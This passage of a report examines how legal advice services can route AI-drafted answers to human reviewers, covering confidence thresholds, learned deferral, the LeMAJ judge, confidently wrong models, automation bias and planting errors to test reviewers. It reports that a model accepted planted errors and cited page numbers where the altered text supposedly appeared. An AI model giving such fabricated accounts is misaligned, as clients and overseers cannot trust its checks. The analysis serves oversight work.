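The service could instead use some of the saved time to check the 400 drafts more carefully. Reviewers would have to catch 94% of the errors in them to get back down to 50 wrong answers. Even if they caught every error, 40 wrong answers would remain in the 600 drafts that nobody reads.

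If reviewers catch as few wrong drafts as the caseworkers did, it hardly matters which drafts they see. In that case, a service should improve its reviewing before deciding which drafts to send to reviewers.

### How software picks the doubtful drafts

The simplest method is a confidence threshold. The software scores each draft, perhaps by asking the model how sure it is or by having it answer several times and measuring how often the answers agree. Drafts that score below the threshold go to a reviewer, as in the proposal for Malaysian pilgrims. The service has to test the scores against real answers before using the threshold.

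Learned deferral also takes account of the reviewer. Developers train a program on past cases in which they know whether the machine was right and whether the person was. The program learns which kinds of case are better left to the machine and which should go to a person. It may find, for example, that the software is unreliable on both immigration and debt, but that this office's supervisors can only fix the debt drafts. For a service that reviews drafts, a reasonable rule is to review whenever:

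chance the draft is wrong × chance the reviewer catches it × cost of the error > cost of the review

Suppose a review costs £3 of a supervisor's time and catches 75% of errors. If a mistake would cost the client £40, the review is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 10%. If it would cost her £4,000, the threshold falls to 0.1%, so a supervisor should see almost every eviction draft. A single confidence threshold for all subjects would not account for this difference. The drawback of learned deferral is that it needs many cases with known answers, and these cases go out of date whenever the law, the model or the staff change.

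A third method is to have a second language model judge the first one's drafts.

### LeMAJ's savings

Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, describe a judge of this kind for questions about contracts. They work at Robin AI, a legal software company, and Amazon Web Services. LeMAJ splits an answer into separate statements and labels each one correct, incorrect or irrelevant. It then lists important points that the answer left out. Two scores follow from the labels:

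correctness = correct statements / (correct + incorrect statements)

relevance = F1, with irrelevant statements lowering precision and missing points lowering recall

An answer skips human review if its correctness is 1 and its relevance is at least 0.80. For LegalBench, a public set of legal questions, the researchers raised the relevance threshold to 0.85. They report that this rule saves up to 50% of review time on the company's own contracts and up to 30% on LegalBench.

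The 50% figure is for non-disclosure agreements, the best result among nine contract types, where review time fell from 10 hours to 5. For limited partnership agreements, it fell only from 15 hours to 13. Across all nine types, total review time fell from 107 hours to 74, or 31%.

These are also estimates, since nobody timed the shorter reviews. On LegalBench, LeMAJ left 99 of 150 answers for lawyers to check, and the estimated review times are almost exactly 99/150 of the old ones. That assumes a doubtful answer takes no longer to review than an obviously good one, which seems unlikely.

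LeMAJ cleared 51 LegalBench answers, which lawyers gave an average score of 0.96 out of 1 for correctness. The shortfall equals two completely wrong answers, or about eight that were only "mostly correct". The researchers also wrote 20 faulty answers to make LegalBench a harder test, but the estimate of time saved apparently leaves them out, because it covers only the original 150 questions.

Cheaper judges had trouble finding errors. In one set of answers, lawyers marked 24 of 2,144 statements as incorrect. Three versions of a small judge model, all trained for the task, marked three, none and one. They still agreed with the lawyers around 80% overall because incorrect statements were so rare. A service that chose its judge by overall agreement could easily pick one that almost never marks an error. Adding artificial errors to the training data raised one version's count to 23, but these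 may not be the same statements the lawyers marked.

AI judges vary widely in how many planted errors they catch. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers altered notes on published studies and asked a model to check them. It accepted nine of ten wrong publication dates and three of four random pieces of text, and for two of those pieces it cited page numbers where the text supposedly appeared. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), a panel of judges deciding by majority vote caught 87% of planted faults in the work of medical AI agents, and adding a checker with fixed rules raised this to 97%.

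An advice service could copy that combination. Ordinary code can reliably check that every draft about rent arrears states the notice date and uses the threshold for that date, whereas a second language model might miss some errors.

### Errors the machine is sure about

All of these methods depend on wrong drafts looking doubtful. But software that has learned the old arrears threshold may confidently give that threshold five times in a row, and a second model may make the same error. In that case, nobody reviews the tenant's draft.

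*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) counted errors of this kind in 60 legal cases. ChatGPT was confidently wrong in four, Perplexity in nine and Meta AI in 19. At those rates, 1,000 drafts would contain about 67, 150 and 317 confident errors, respectively. All three figures exceed the 40 assumed in the example above, though 60 cases is a small sample.

If the 400 most doubtful drafts held only 100 of the 200 errors, the service would send out 125 wrong answers instead of 80. Errors made with high confidence are also likely to come in groups, so the 100 that no reviewer reads might include the answers to every tenant with the same kind of notice.

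The best protection is to check some of the high-confidence drafts too. In the original example, 40 of the 600 unread drafts are wrong. A reviewer who read 50 of them at random and caught 75% of the errors would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one. If that error was in the arrears threshold, staff could search for every other draft that used it.

### Remedies for weak review

Of the common remedies, having the reviewer answer first has the best evidence. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people who had to decide before seeing the machine's recommendation relied on it less when it was wrong. But reviewers who answer first can still switch to a wrong answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images before and after seeing an AI's advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%, they dropped a correct judgement for the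 AI's wrong one, and in another 29 the advice corrected a mistake. The 7% understates the risk from wrong advice, because the 560 include assessments in which the AI was right.

Another drawback of answering first is that a Citizens Advice supervisor who worked out a full answer before opening Caddy's draft would save no time. It would be quicker to write down only what the result depends on, such as "notice in June, three-month threshold, owes two and a half", and then open the draft. This seems sensible, but it needs its own test because the research had people make the whole decision.

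The evidence for showing sources is more mixed. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) reports that in a 2021 study by Norkute and colleagues, highlighting the source text increased legal experts' trust in summaries and reduced their editing time. Neither result shows that the experts caught more errors, and automation bias would also increase trust and reduce editing. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance but reduce it when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone.

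So a link to the exact paragraph on notice dates should help more than a link to a 40-page guide, but the reviewer still has to read it. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender describes asking research tools about the insanity defence in Missouri and getting reasonable-sounding text that cited a case, but the case didn't support the text.

Links to sources also do little to help reviewers catch omissions, because a draft has no links for points it leaves out. Farzi and colleagues have built a prototype that lists facts from a witness's testimony that are missing from the summary. They haven't yet tested whether lawyers who use it catch more omissions. A language model makes the list, so the list can also leave out facts.

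The most direct way to measure how well a reviewer catches mistakes is to plant known errors in the drafts. If a supervisor catches 30 of 40, their true detection rate is probably between 60% and 86%, and even that range is far more informative than an approval rate. Somebody has to record each planted error and remove it before the draft can reach a client. The errors should also resemble real ones, because a reviewer who spots a misspelt name may still miss that a rule changed in May.

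It is less clear whether planting errors makes people more careful. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* also surveyed 380 law students. Those who had come across invented cases several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had never come across one. Seeing errors may have taught them to check, but students who check more will also find more invented cases.

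There is little evidence for limiting reviewers' caseloads. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure didn't make experts give up correct judgements more often, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates worse. The Colorado adjudicators edited well without a backlog, but the trial didn't compare them with adjudicators under pressure. A manager could test the effect of workload fairly easily by planting the same kinds of error on quiet and busy days, and could lower the daily limit if reviewers catch fewer on busy days.
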